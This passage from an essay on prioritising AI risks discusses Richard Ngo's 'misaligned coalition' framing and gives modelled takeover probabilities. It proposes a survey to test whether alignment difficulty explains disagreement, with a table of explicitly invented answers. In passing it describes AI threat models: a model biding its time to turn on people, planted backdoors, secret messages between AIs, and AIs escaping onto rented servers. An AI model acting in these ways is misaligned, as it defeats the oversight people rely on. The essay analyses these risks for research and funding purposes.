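The 1,072 pairs also come from only 69 arguments, so one guest with an unusual view can affect dozens of pairs. One host chose the guests, who are mostly prominent men in technology and academia. Some of the figures don't quite match either, since 36.9% of 1,072 is about 395 causal roots, but Truong and colleagues classified 518. When they analyzed a larger set of 7,477 pairs, moral roots were still less common than expected, but definitional roots were no longer more common than expected. The evidence that people agree extinction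 is bad is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are arguing about words.

### Does the ranking need separate sources at all?

All of this assumes that misuse and misalignment are different enough to rank. Richard Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that people should drop the distinction. A person who misuses an AI tool does the harm with it, but a person who misuses an AI agent only gives an instruction, and the AI does the rest by itself. From then on, it looks much the same as a misaligned AI that had the idea itself.

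Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps too. Developers need to monitor AI for misalignment and users for misuse, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Checking whether a model is waiting for the right moment to turn against people resembles looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted in it. A secret message from one AI that makes another misbehave resembles a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules.

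Ngo thinks the identity of the actor matters more for governance. If terrorists are the main biological threat, keeping models closed makes sense. If armies are the main threat, they will have the AI anyway, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. A misaligned AI on a rented server is also a very different problem from one running throughout an army. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, and says it is often unnecessary to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

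On this view, the ranking that matters is between small and large coalitions. The model's baseline chance of a takeover is 12%. If takeovers would start inside companies and armies, the risk from large actors is 20.8% and the risk from small ones is 5.3%. If they would start with systems that had escaped onto rented servers, the risk from large actors is 8.8% and the risk from small ones is 17.3%. Alignment difficulty still affects the size of the takeover risk, but it doesn't determine whether that risk is attributed to large or small actors.

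The overlap is useful to a funder, because work that reduces both risks is worth doing whichever ranks first. But monitoring that can catch a criminal customer or a scheming model won't stop a chief executive who controls the monitors. Teaching AI to follow instructions better doesn't help against a person who gives bad ones. And in Critch's scenario of industrial dehumanization, people could die out without anyone seizing power illegitimately, so there might be no coalition to stop. People who worry most about misuse, power concentration or structural risk would still have grounds to disagree.

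### A study that could settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration asked how solving alignment would change people's estimates of total risk. In a decisive study, the same people would be asked how solving alignment would change their ranking of AI risks.

The study would start by recruiting enough people who rank each source of risk first. Participants would all get the same definitions, including whether an AI that cooperates only because it is paid counts as aligned. As in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, they would then suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and estimate how likely each source was to have been the main cause.

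Next, they would answer the same question for several fixed levels of difficulty. One version would fix only the technical problem, for example by telling people that human feedback is enough to align any system, or that no known technique is enough. Another would fix *d* at a value such as 0.3. Comparing the two would show how much of the effect of speed, agency and developers' effort comes from changing the chance of misalignment. People would answer hypothetical questions instead of reading persuasive essays, because Field's texts hardly changed anyone's mind.

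A simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen participants put different sources first. This chance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of participants who put each source first. The table uses invented answers.

| | Takeover first | Power concentration first | Misuse first | Structural risk first | Chance that two people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view of difficulty | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 71.5% |
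| Alignment is easy | 10% | 35% | 35% | 20% | 70.5% |
| Alignment is moderately hard | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 68.5% |
| Alignment is nearly impossible | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 34.5% |

If the single-crux hypothesis were right, the figure in each of the last three rows would be near zero. Holding difficulty fixed changes which source is most popular, but it removes much of the disagreement only if alignment is nearly impossible, and even then about half remains. If participants on average gave the three levels probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the expected disagreement would be about 59%, or 18% less than at the start.

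Some disagreement would remain even if the hypothesis were true, because people answer hypothetical questions inconsistently. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would show how often their answers change. If 10% of participants changed their top risk for no reason, a small remaining disagreement between people would be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

The study would also need to fix each rival belief in the same way. Participants would rank the risks assuming, in turn, that takeoff is slow, that AI has no lasting goals, that defense beats attack, and that no government would abuse obedient AI. If fixing difficulty removed 18% of the disagreement and fixing takeoff speed removed 25%, difficulty wouldn't be the most important crux. To allow for moral views, participants would also rank the risks by expected loss.

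Finally, the questions would have to separate the effect of beliefs about alignment difficulty on rankings from a common cause of both. Someone who learns that alignment is easy might also conclude that she was wrong about AI progress in general, and change her ranking because of that. Half the participants could therefore hold their other beliefs fixed, while the other half revised any beliefs they thought the news should change. If rankings moved only in the second group, beliefs about difficulty would mainly be a sign of a person's outlook.
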